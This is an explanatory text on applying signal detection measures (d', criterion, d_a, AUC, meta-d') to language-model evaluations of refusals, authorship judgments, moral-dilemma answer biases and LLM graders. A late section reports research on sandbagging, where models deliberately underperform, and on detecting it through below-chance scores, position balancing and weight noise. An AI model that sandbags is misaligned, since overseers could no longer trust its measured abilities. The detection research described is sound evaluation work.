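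If a model decodes greedily, almost all the spread in the evidence comes from differences between requests. Its d' then depends on the set of requests as well as the model, and a set with more borderline cases will give a lower value.

The finding that P and Q are equally sensitive also depends on the assumed distributions. An older theory, described in an appendix from the National Academies, assumes that the observer either detects the signal or guesses. Under that theory, sensitivity is (H − F)/(1 − F), which is 86% for Model P and 67% for Model Q. Determining which theory is right, or whether the two distributions are equally wide, requires each model's hit and false-alarm rates at several criteria rather than just one.

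### Rates of 0% and 100%

If a model refuses every harmful request, z(H) is infinite and d' has no usable value. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of responses and 1 to the number of trials before calculating each rate, whether or not the rate is extreme. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared it with a rule that changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N) for N trials. In simulations, the log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d' on average, while the other rule could overestimate or underestimate it.

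Suppose a model refuses all 50 harmful requests and 5 of 50 harmless ones. Adding 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total gives corrected rates of 50.5/51 and 5.5/51, and a d' of 3.57. With 500 requests of each kind and the same percentages, d' is 4.37. The difference of 0.8 comes from the number of trials, so near-perfect models should be compared on equal numbers of trials, or preferably on harder items.

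Neither correction works well when the criterion is extreme. In one of Hautus's simulations, with a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of only 0.56. Hautus recommends collecting graded ratings instead of yes/no answers, because ratings provide several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, most of them less extreme. A language model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" can serve as the ratings.

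### Converting a forced-choice score

In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the model would see one harmful and one harmless request and pick the one with more evidence of harm. The difference between the two amounts of evidence has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because both amounts vary. The probability of a correct choice is therefore Φ(d'/√2), which gives:

d' = √2 · z(proportion correct)

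Models P and Q should both pick the harmful request in 90% of pairs. This is higher than their balanced accuracy of 80% because seeing both requests makes the task easier, but it reflects the same sensitivity. Picking correctly in 75% of pairs corresponds to a d' of 0.95. These conversions assume that the model doesn't prefer the first or second position.

### Why a yes/no threshold is not a sensitivity

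Models A and B from the opening example had the same sensitivity but different thresholds. Their psychometric functions have the form

P(yes) = Φ(x − k)

where x is the strength of the cue, in standard deviations of the evidence, and k is 1 for Model A and 2 for Model B. The curve reaches 50% where x = k, so the stricter cut-off doubles the threshold without affecting how well the model separates the levels:

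| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms (x = 0) | 16% | 2.3% |
| d' between level 2 and no cue | 2 | 2 |
| Level for 75% correct in forced choice | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If an experimenter reported only the 50% thresholds, Model B would appear half as sensitive as Model A.

People can move their own thresholds in this way. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* describes an experiment in which observers judged whether a blob lay above or below the line between two others. Answering "up" whenever they were unsure shifted the psychometric function sideways without changing its slope. Stanislaw and Todorov give a less deliberate example. People have higher measured thresholds for swear words than for neutral words. This may be because they wait until they are surer before reporting a swear word, since a false alarm is more embarrassing. Some psychologists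 instead took the difference as a sign that the mind blocks unpleasant stimuli.

### Base rates and costs

Accuracy, unlike H and F, depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of requests are harmful, Model P handles 70.2% of all requests correctly and Model Q handles 89.8%. A model that never refuses would handle 99% correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the best criterion if complying with a harmful request is worse than refusing a harmless one.

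Lecture slides from NYU derive the criterion that gives the best average result. The observer should respond when the evidence is at least β times as likely with a signal as without one, where

β = (share without signal / share with signal) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With equally wide normal distributions, this puts the criterion at

c = ln β / d'

If 1% of requests are harmful and both errors are equally bad, β is 99 and the best c for Models P and Q is 2.54, at which they would refuse only 5% of harmful requests. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this offsets the rarity of harmful requests and the best c is 0. Model P's criterion is ideal when a miss is about 196 times as bad as a false alarm, and Model Q's when it is about 50 times as bad. Model P does better than Model Q if the ratio is above 99. Calling Model P overcautious therefore requires a judgment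 about how bad misses are relative to false alarms, which d' and c do not measure.

### Bias manipulations on language models

The theory's main assumption is that an experimenter can shift an observer's bias without changing its sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this on six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and on their post-trained versions. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant.

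The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. Laubrock scored the evidence for each text as the log-probability of the answer "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), then used the forced-choice formula to calculate d' from the share of human–AI pairs in which the AI text scored higher. This d' does not depend on where the model's cut-off lies.

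To manipulate bias, Laubrock added a sentence stating that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were written by AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share, so the criterion could not shift much. The average shift across all 72 comparisons was 1.19.

Sensitivity changed much less, by an average of 0.14 in no consistent direction, but the change was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where neither prompt produced nearly constant answers, the criterion changed reliably in all 14 and d' in three. The assumption is therefore a good approximation for these models, though not exact. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d' between two prompts is weak evidence that sensitivity has changed.

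Reversing the order of the two answer options also moved the criterion by an average of 0.78. Laubrock concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, and compares the base and post-trained models on identical prompts.

### Sensitivity below chance

Many of the models' judgments were worse than chance. After post-training, Qwen3-8B judged the newspaper segments with a d' of −1.01, so the AI text had the higher AI score in only about 24% of pairs. Sampling error can produce slightly negative values, but this one was too far below zero to be explained that way.

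A negative d' means that the typical AI text gives the model less evidence for "AI" than the typical human text does. Bias cannot explain this either, because a general preference for "human" lowers the AI score of every text by the same amount, which leaves the texts in the same order.

To test whether the models lacked the necessary information, Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict authorship from a model's internal activations. The probes' median d' was 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models therefore had the information, but it was fairly superficial, since classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well.

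The signs of AI writing differ between the newspaper segments and the chat messages, so a probe trained on the newspaper segments put the chat messages in the wrong order. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and formal language as signs of AI, but in the chat messages these were more typical of the students. The models' backwards answers may therefore come partly from applying a fixed rule to a genre it doesn't fit, rather than simply from recognising AI writing and reversing the answer.

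A training experiment supports this explanation. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles:

| | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| With labelled news judgments | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |

The labels greatly improved the accuracy of answers on two kinds of text but pushed accuracy on the third below chance. Probes found about as much authorship information in the models after fine-tuning as before, so the training mainly changed how the models used that information in their answers.

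Ordinary post-training lowered d' by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. To locate the change in OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base model and a version from the first stage of post-training. Halfway through the network, swapping the states at the question and answer cue after the text transferred most or all of the difference, while swapping the states at the words of the text had no effect on the judgments. In Apertus's lower layers, however, the states at the words of the text also contributed, so post-training changed that model's representation of the text to some extent.

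Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the base models' answers had a d' of −0.88 for Apertus and 0.80 for OLMo 2. The first stage of post-training raised d' to 4.54, the highest measurable value, for Apertus and to 3.36 for OLMo 2. Both base models also answered "False" almost every time, but correcting this bias would not have been enough, because Apertus's d' of −0.88 gives only about 33% correct answers even with an unbiased criterion.

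In other cases, a badly placed criterion is the main problem. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), models gave yes/no judgments of validity. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the items well in every model, and a probe added little for the larger ones. Yet the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was only 50% accurate. Moving the criterion by adjusting a single number raised its accuracy to 81%. The same method raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 85% to 94%.

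A gap between a probe's findings and a model's answers can therefore have two causes, which need different remedies. If the model's own scores rank the items correctly, moving the criterion will help. If the scores rank them badly, the model must learn to use the information differently.

### How the models used a stated base rate

Laubrock also checked whether the criterion moved by the right amount. An ideal observer that takes the stated share at face value should shift its log-odds by the same amount for every text when the share rises from 20% to 80%:

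ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The odds of "AI" should become 16 times as high. They became only 1.2 to 4 times as high in the base models, but between 39 and about 56,000 times as high in five of the six post-trained models. In the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, the factor was about 3 both before and after post-training.

Part of this overreaction arises because the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Relative to the spread of scores among similar texts, the stated share shifted the base models' scores by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and the post-trained models' scores by 2.0 to 5.3. Changing the wording to state the human share first nearly halved the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B.

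The shift was nearly the same for every text in the base models, as expected if only the criterion changed, but it varied considerably between texts in the post-trained models. Laubrock speculates that the post-trained models treat the sentence less as background information and more as a hint about the expected answer.

### Confidence and metacognition

Psychologists use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is difficult to compare between models because it depends on how well each model does the task.

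An unbiased ideal observer might report high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than one unit from the cut-off. If its d' is 2, it will be highly confident in 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. If its d' is 1, the figures are 45% and 22%. Its confidence is less informative at the lower d', although it uses all the evidence it has in both cases.

Meta-d' corrects for this. It is the d' at which an ideal observer would produce the recorded confidence ratings. Suppose an observer with a d' of 2 is highly confident in 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. Its meta-d' is 1, because an ideal observer with a d' of 1 would produce those ratings. Its M-ratio, which is meta-d' divided by d', is 0.5. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers. The ratio exceeds 1 when the ratings contain more information than expected,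 for instance because the observer gathered more evidence after answering.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same answer. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the other two, with a new conversation for every sentence.

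| d' and M-ratio | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.24, 0.86 | 2.31, 0.87 | 2.84, 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24, 0.69 | 2.52, 0.65 | 1.26, 0.71 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27, 0.90 | 2.30, 0.77 | 1.24, 0.69 |

All three models gave informative ratings, but none used all the available information. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, even though DeepSeek's d' fell by more than half. A common measure that ignores d' would have made their metacognition appear to vary with the task. Mistral's M-ratio did vary, so an M-ratio measured on one task may not hold for another. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Cacioli, which covered four domains of knowledge, also found substantial variation within models.

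The ratio depends on the same assumptions about the distributions as d' does. It also describes only the ratings, and Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models monitor themselves.

### Whether the criterion moves when errors are costly

In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A cautious observer should then give that answer less often. A risk attached to the first answer should lower c, and a risk attached to the second should raise it. The three values in each cell are c with the first answer risky, with no stated risk and with the second answer risky:

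| | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.63, 0.25, 0.93 | −1.21, −0.13, 1.00 | −1.43, −0.03, 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.14, 0.21, 0.31 | −0.43, 0.05, 0.23 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.83 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.14, 0.39, 0.70 | −0.27, 0.17, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.21, 0.57 |

GPT-5's criterion moved by far the most, and always in the expected direction. With a d' of 3.24, its shift from 0.25 to 0.93 would reduce wrong uses of the risky answer from 3% to 0.5% and correct uses from 91% to 76%. The other models' criteria mostly moved in the expected direction too, with two clear exceptions. Mistral's did not move when the second answer was risky in the speech task, and DeepSeek's did not move when the first answer was risky in the missing-word task.

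Sensitivity changed significantly in 4 of the 27 comparisons between risk conditions. The largest change was 41%, for GPT-5 in the missing-word task, so the risk warning there affected sensitivity as well as the criterion. Dividing c by d' to account for these changes gave the same pattern of results. The experiment tests the direction of the criterion shifts, not whether their size suited the stakes.

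### When a criterion can be read as a policy

c is measured from the midpoint between two sets of items, so changing the items can change it. The sign of c therefore doesn't show on its own whether a model is cautious or reckless, and models' criteria are comparable only when the models judge the same items. Suppose a model refuses whenever the evidence of harm exceeds 1, and the average harmful request is at 2. If the average harmless request is at 0, c is 0. If the experimenter replaces the harmless requests with more suspicious-looking ones whose average is 1, c becomes −0.5. The model now appears too ready to refuse, although its cut-off has not moved.

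The spread of the evidence matters as well. Lee, Denison and Ma (2023), in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*, point out that d' and c are two measurements that depend on three unknown quantities: the strength of the signal, the spread of the evidence and the position of the cut-off. In this example, the cut-off stays at 1.5:

| | Average signal | Spread | Cut-off | d' | c |
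|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Second condition | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.25 |

An observer can seem readier to respond when only the evidence has changed. Lee and colleagues used this argument against a study of human attention in which people were readier to report a faint pattern where they were not attending. The original researchers inferred that the cut-off for reporting was fixed. Lee and colleagues show that a cut-off that only partly adjusts to the change in evidence would produce the same data.

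This problem is somewhat easier with language models, because an experimenter can read the log-odds of the two answers. Under greedy decoding, the cut-off between two one-word answers is always at zero log-odds, so any change in c comes from the scores shifting or spreading out. The experimenter can look at the scores to see which has happened. In Laubrock's study, the spread among similar texts was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones.

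Two models that weigh errors identically should have different criteria if their sensitivities differ, because the ideal c is ln β / d'. If β is 2, the ideal c is 0.69 for a model with a d' of 1 and 0.23 for a model with a d' of 3. The product of c and d', which equals ln β, is therefore better than c for comparing how models trade one error against the other.

Finally, a criterion that reflects a policy should move when there is a reason to move it. Lee and colleagues argue that an experiment can test whether a criterion is flexible only if the observer has an incentive to move it. For a language model, the prompt could state different penalties for errors or different base rates for the same items. The criterion should then move in the right direction, by a similar amount for every item, and the answers must vary enough for the shift to be visible. It should not move when the experimenter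 changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the answer options. The criteria in Laubrock's authorship task do move with irrelevant changes, so they cannot be read as a settled policy about accusing writers of using AI.

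## Biases towards an answer word, a position or a verdict

The order of the answer options can shift the criterion, c, because a yes/no answer combines a judgment with a choice of word and a choice of position, and c is the sum of their effects.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is this request harmful?" for 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its c is +0.38, like Model Q's. The model may need strong evidence before it judges a request harmful. But it may also avoid the word "yes", prefer the option listed last, or be reluctant to answer any question affirmatively.

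Asking "Is this request harmless?" helps to separate these explanations. The experimenter still counts judgments of "harmful", which the model now expresses with "no". If the original result comes from a strict criterion for judging requests harmful, c should stay at +0.38. If it comes from a bias towards "no", the model will now call more requests harmful, and c should become −0.38. If c is instead −0.10, the part that stays the same is (0.38 − 0.10)/2 = 0.14 and the part that reverses is (0.38 + 0.10)/2 = 0.24, so most of the model's apparent reluctance to call requests harmful comes from the bias towards "no". This calculation assumes that the model is equally sensitive under both wordings and treats them as exact opposites.

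### Reversing the question and the option order

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, applied this idea to moral dilemmas. Each dilemma has a cost-benefit option, which does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and an option that follows the rule. Because the dilemmas have no correct answers, responses can't be scored as hits or false alarms, so Huang uses probabilities instead of d' and c.

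The basic unit is a flip pair, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" asked about the same course. Let p+ be the probability that the model supports the cost-benefit course when "yes" expresses support, and p− the probability when "no" does. Then

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

Here z estimates the model's stance, from −1 (against the course) to +1 (for it), and b measures the pull towards "yes". A consistent model has the same p+ and p−, so its b is 0. These are invented figures for one dilemma, with both option orders:

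| | "Yes" listed first | "No" listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" to "Do you approve?" (p+) | 20% | 40% |
| Says "no" to "Do you oppose?" (p−) | 90% | 70% |
| Stance (z) | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Pull towards "yes" (b) | −0.7 | −0.3 |

With "yes" listed first, the model tends to answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of the course and when asked whether it opposes it. An experimenter who asked only the first question would conclude that the model rejects the course, and one who asked only the second would conclude that it accepts it. Comparing both answers in the flip pair shows that the model's stance is nearly neutral and that it has a strong bias towards "no".

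Comparing the two orders separates this pull into two parts. Half the sum of the b values, −0.5, is the word term, which does not depend on the order. Half the difference, (−0.7 + 0.3)/2 = −0.2, is the position term, and its minus sign means that the model favours the option listed last. The two terms add up to the b value of −0.7 when "yes" comes first.

The word term is still ambiguous because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore also told the models to answer with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Varying the question, the meaning of the letters and the order of the options gives eight versions. A consistent model gives the affirmative verdict in four of them, whatever its stance, and preferences for a letter or a position cancel out. If a model affirms in six of the eight, its verdict attachment is (6 − 2)/8 = +0.5.

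### Twenty dilemmas and ten models

Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 established dilemmas about matters such as sacrificing people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. The models ran in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning they allowed. Each of the 1.35 million trials used a fresh conversation at temperature 1. Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main analysis uses the other 18. Its confidence intervals come from resampling dilemmas rather than trials.

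Huang measured each model's stance without yes/no answers by asking it to rate how acceptable each course was. The task had 24 versions, which differed in the range and direction of the scale, the wording and the course being rated. Ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the stance θ is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus that of the alternative. Average ratings of 0.7 and 0.4, respectively, give a θ of +0.3.

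Two of the models, both with reasoning turned off, show very different patterns:

| | Apparent bias (b with "yes" first) | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's bias is the largest in the study, and nearly all of it is towards an answer word and a position. Luna would pass an ordinary reversed-question check, but with neutral labels it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, where a consistent model would give it 50%. Luna's bias towards that verdict also appeared with four other pairs of labels and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

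Both results need some caution. For Sonnet 4.5, the scoring program could read complete sets of yes/no answers in only 43% of the planned cases, and the verdict figure is based on 11 dilemmas. For Luna, the size of the attachment depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. When Huang repeated the experiment with a separate question about each course instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero, and its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29.

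It is also unclear why Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict did not appear in the original yes/no questions, where answering "yes" also gives the affirmative verdict. Either a bias of about −0.45 towards the word "no" cancelled it, or it is weaker when the model answers in words. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's behaviour with these particular questions and labels, not a general tendency to agree.

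Every configuration nevertheless had at least one bias component whose interval excluded zero, and 20 of the 23 still did after correcting for multiple comparisons and removing very small effects. Reasoning reduced bias in some cases. It brought Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting, but its apparent bias hardly changed, so a reversed-question check would not have detected the improvement.

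### How firm answers can hide a bias

A model that would answer the same way almost regardless of the wording shows little bias on that dilemma, even if the wording does pull on it. Huang separates the pull from the firmness of the answers by fitting

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. The formula gives two psychometric functions with stance as the stimulus level. Their thresholds are at −m and +m, so m measures how far the response form shifts the curve. The parameter s measures how gradually the answers change. A small s means that the model switches abruptly from rejecting to supporting a course as θ passes the threshold.

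Take a model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1:

| Stance θ | p+ | p− | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 73% | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |

The response form has an equally strong pull in every row, but b almost vanishes at θ = 0.6 because both probabilities are close to their ceiling, which is called saturation. An experimenter who used only dilemmas on which this model has a firm view would wrongly conclude that the wording doesn't affect the model's answers.

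Three configurations with little apparent bias illustrate the difference. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a strong pull towards either word should have been visible. Its estimated m for the word was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09, which still allows a modest bias. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests opposing pulls towards "no" and towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly (s = 0.03) that the data cannot show whether it is robust.

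Huang also used the fit to predict how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The fit predicted an average word term of −0.44 and an average position term of −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. It predicted individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position term better. The fit is therefore more useful for spotting saturation than for correcting the answer to a particular question.

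### Choosing a response format

The simplest remedy is to reverse the question and balance the option order. Averaging over the versions cancels biases towards an answer word or a position in the estimated stance, but it cannot recover a judgment when those biases are strong enough to hide it. For example, a model that answers "no" to everything has a z of 0 on every dilemma, whatever its stance.

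A forced choice between two described options avoids the words "yes" and "no", but it introduces position bias. Suppose a model picks the harmful request in 95% of pairs where that request comes first and 75% where it comes second. Converting the overall score of 85% gives a d' of 1.47, while applying z to each score separately, averaging the results and multiplying by √2 gives 1.64. The first figure is lower because of position bias, so experimenters should record accuracy by position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions by placing the correct answer at each position in turn.

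A model can also favor an option because of its label. *ABCD* (2026) recommends giving all the options the same label and having the model write out its answer in full, which a program then matches to the options by meaning. This produced more stable scores than labeling the options with the usual letters.

Graded ratings avoid the two-way choice. In Huang's study, the typical spread between equivalent versions of the rating task was 0.10 to 0.21, much smaller than the largest yes/no biases. But ratings also vary with the form of the task, such as the direction of the scale, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes declined to give a number for a moral question.

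The last option is to let the model answer in its own words and have another model record the decision. Huang collected 23,035 such answers from 21 configurations, and graders from two model families agreed on 99.3% of those that both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one grader found a decision and the other found none. The recorded decisions also agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations.

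Different models can make the same mistakes, so this agreement does not prove that the graders are right. Huang also judged 120 hard cases without seeing the graders' labels. Huang and the graders almost always agreed on which course an answer favoured, but Huang agreed with one grader in only 88% of cases, and with the other in 78%, on whether the answer made a commitment. Free text works well for these dilemmas because most answers state a clear decision. It would be less reliable for responses that are harder to classify, such as partial refusals.

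### The grader as a second observer

A grading model has its own hits and false alarms. Let q₁ be the share of true responses that it detects, and q₀ the share of non-responses that it correctly rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the measured rate:

measured rate = q₁ × true rate + (1 − q₀) × (1 − true rate)

The table applies this formula to Model Q's hit rate and false-alarm rate to show how the grader changes d' and c. The second row uses the error rates from an example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The third uses the error rates measured in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) for a GPT-5.4 grader that judged whether two peer reviewers had made the same criticism.

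| Grader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| 10% misses, 30% false positives | 72% | 36% | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| 12.9% misses, 3.2% false positives | 62% | 12% | 1.50 | +0.45 |

The grader in the second row nearly halves the measured sensitivity and makes a model that is reluctant to refuse look slightly too ready to refuse. Most of this error comes from false positives, which are compliant responses that the grader marks as refusals. Model Q complies with 90% of harmless requests but only 30% of harmful ones, so these false positives raise the false-alarm rate much more than the hit rate and bring the two rates closer together.

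Even rare false positives by the grader can lower the measured d' substantially when the model's true false-alarm rate is low. A model with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a d' of 2.85. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of non-responses and misses nothing, the measured false-alarm rate is 6% and d' falls to 2.13.

If the experimenter knows the grader's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction reverses the formula:

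true rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the second row of the table, this turns 36% back into (0.36 − 0.30)/0.60 = 10%. Dividing by 0.60 also makes the standard error 1.7 times as large, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader discriminates poorly, and that reusing the same error rates for several models assumes that the grader's error rates don't differ between them.

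A psychophysical experiment also needs the grader to make the same errors with and without the signal. A grader that sees an alarming prompt may be more likely to call the answer a refusal, creating a difference that does not come from the model under test. The experimenter can hide the prompt from the grader where possible, or measure the grader's errors separately at each stimulus level. Both require a sample of answers with trusted labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting the grader's false-accept and false-reject rates against such labels, with intervals that account for several answers to the same question.

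### Scores below chance

An observer can also choose wrong answers on purpose. In AI research, deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. It can make a capable model look insensitive, but a forced-choice task can reveal it. An observer who knows nothing about the answer should score at chance, so scoring reliably lower requires information about which answer is correct.

Psychologists use this logic to detect people who fake an impairment. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared unable to tell which of two sets of coins was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would make ten straight errors with a probability of (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%.

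The test needs more trials when there are more options. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) gives an example with four options and 20 trials, where a guesser gets at most one answer right only 2.4% of the time. With ten options, a guesser gets all 20 wrong 12% of the time, so even a score of zero would not be significantly below chance. It takes 29 straight errors to bring that probability below 5%.

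A score below chance is evidence that a model's answers carry information about the correct ones, but not necessarily that the model is failing on purpose. Steffens and colleagues note that equipment faults and systematic mistakes can also produce such a score, and a wrong answer key would have the same effect. Laubrock's models scored below chance on authorship without being told to fail. Comparing the score with the model's performance on the same items under ordinary instructions helps to distinguish deliberate failure from these other causes.

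A score at chance doesn't rule out deception. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that forced choice tests detect only 40% to 60% of people who feign an impairment, while correctly clearing about 95% of genuine cases. Many feigners deliberately mix right and wrong answers. The paper also describes an earlier study in which feigners scored below chance on easy items and moved towards chance on harder ones. Honest performance falls towards chance from above as items get harder, so plotting accuracy against difficulty can reveal a pattern that the total score doesn't show.

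Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the test on three small language models. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, with and without an instruction to underperform. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the chance level of 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly did not follow the instruction. But both could avoid correct answers when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer, with scores falling as low as 2.4% and 3.0%.

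Llama-3-8B did follow the instruction, mostly by choosing options E and F. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) rotated the answers to different positions to check whether the content of those options was responsible. Llama still chose E about half the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. A tendency to choose E is enough to produce the 4.3%, even though it looks like deliberate avoidance of the correct answer. A below-chance test must therefore balance the positions of the correct answers.

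Cacioli suggests looking for a sudden change in how evenly a model spreads its answers over the positions. On a scale where 1 is perfectly even, Llama scored 0.97 under normal instructions and 0.68 when told to underperform. Only one model showed this pattern, and nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would cause it. A model that avoided correct answers by their content could score below chance without showing this change.

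An experimenter who can modify a model's weights can also test for deliberate underperformance by adding random noise to them. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that this can raise the score of a model that is underperforming on purpose. Noise should normally lower a score, so a clear rise suggests that the model was capable of more, even if its original score was above chance.

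## Choosing the measure to report

Even with balanced positions and an accurate grader, an experimenter must choose a number to summarise the responses, and different numbers can lead to different conclusions. Take an observer whose evidence averages 0 without a signal and 2 with one. The evidence also varies more when the signal is present, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. These are the observer's results at three cut-offs:

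| | Cut-off at 0 | Cut-off at 1 | Cut-off at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 16% | 2.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 77% | 74% |
| Hit rate / false-alarm rate | 1.7 | 4.3 | 22 |
| d' | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| d_a | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The evidence is the same in every column, but d' doubles as the cut-off rises. An experimenter who compared a neutral prompt with one that raised the model's cut-off could wrongly report a gain in sensitivity.

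### Unequal variance, d_a and AUC

The formula d' = z(H) − z(F) assumes that the evidence varies equally with and without the signal. Checking this requires hit and false-alarm rates at several cut-offs. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives the z-transformed ROC, or z-ROC, which is a straight line if both distributions are normal. Its slope is

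s = standard deviation without the signal / standard deviation with it

In the example, z(H) falls from 1 to 0 while z(F) falls from 0 to −2, so the slope s is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean equal variance.

The measure d_a allows for the difference by using an average of the two spreads (the root mean square) as its unit:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here the square root is 1.26 and the bracket is 1 at every cut-off. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. Graded ratings or the log-odds of the two answers can be used to estimate s, but plain yes/no answers can't. Like d', d_a assumes normal distributions.

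AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random item with the signal yields more evidence than a random item without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't assume that the evidence distributions are normal, but if they are, AUC equals Φ(d_a/√2).

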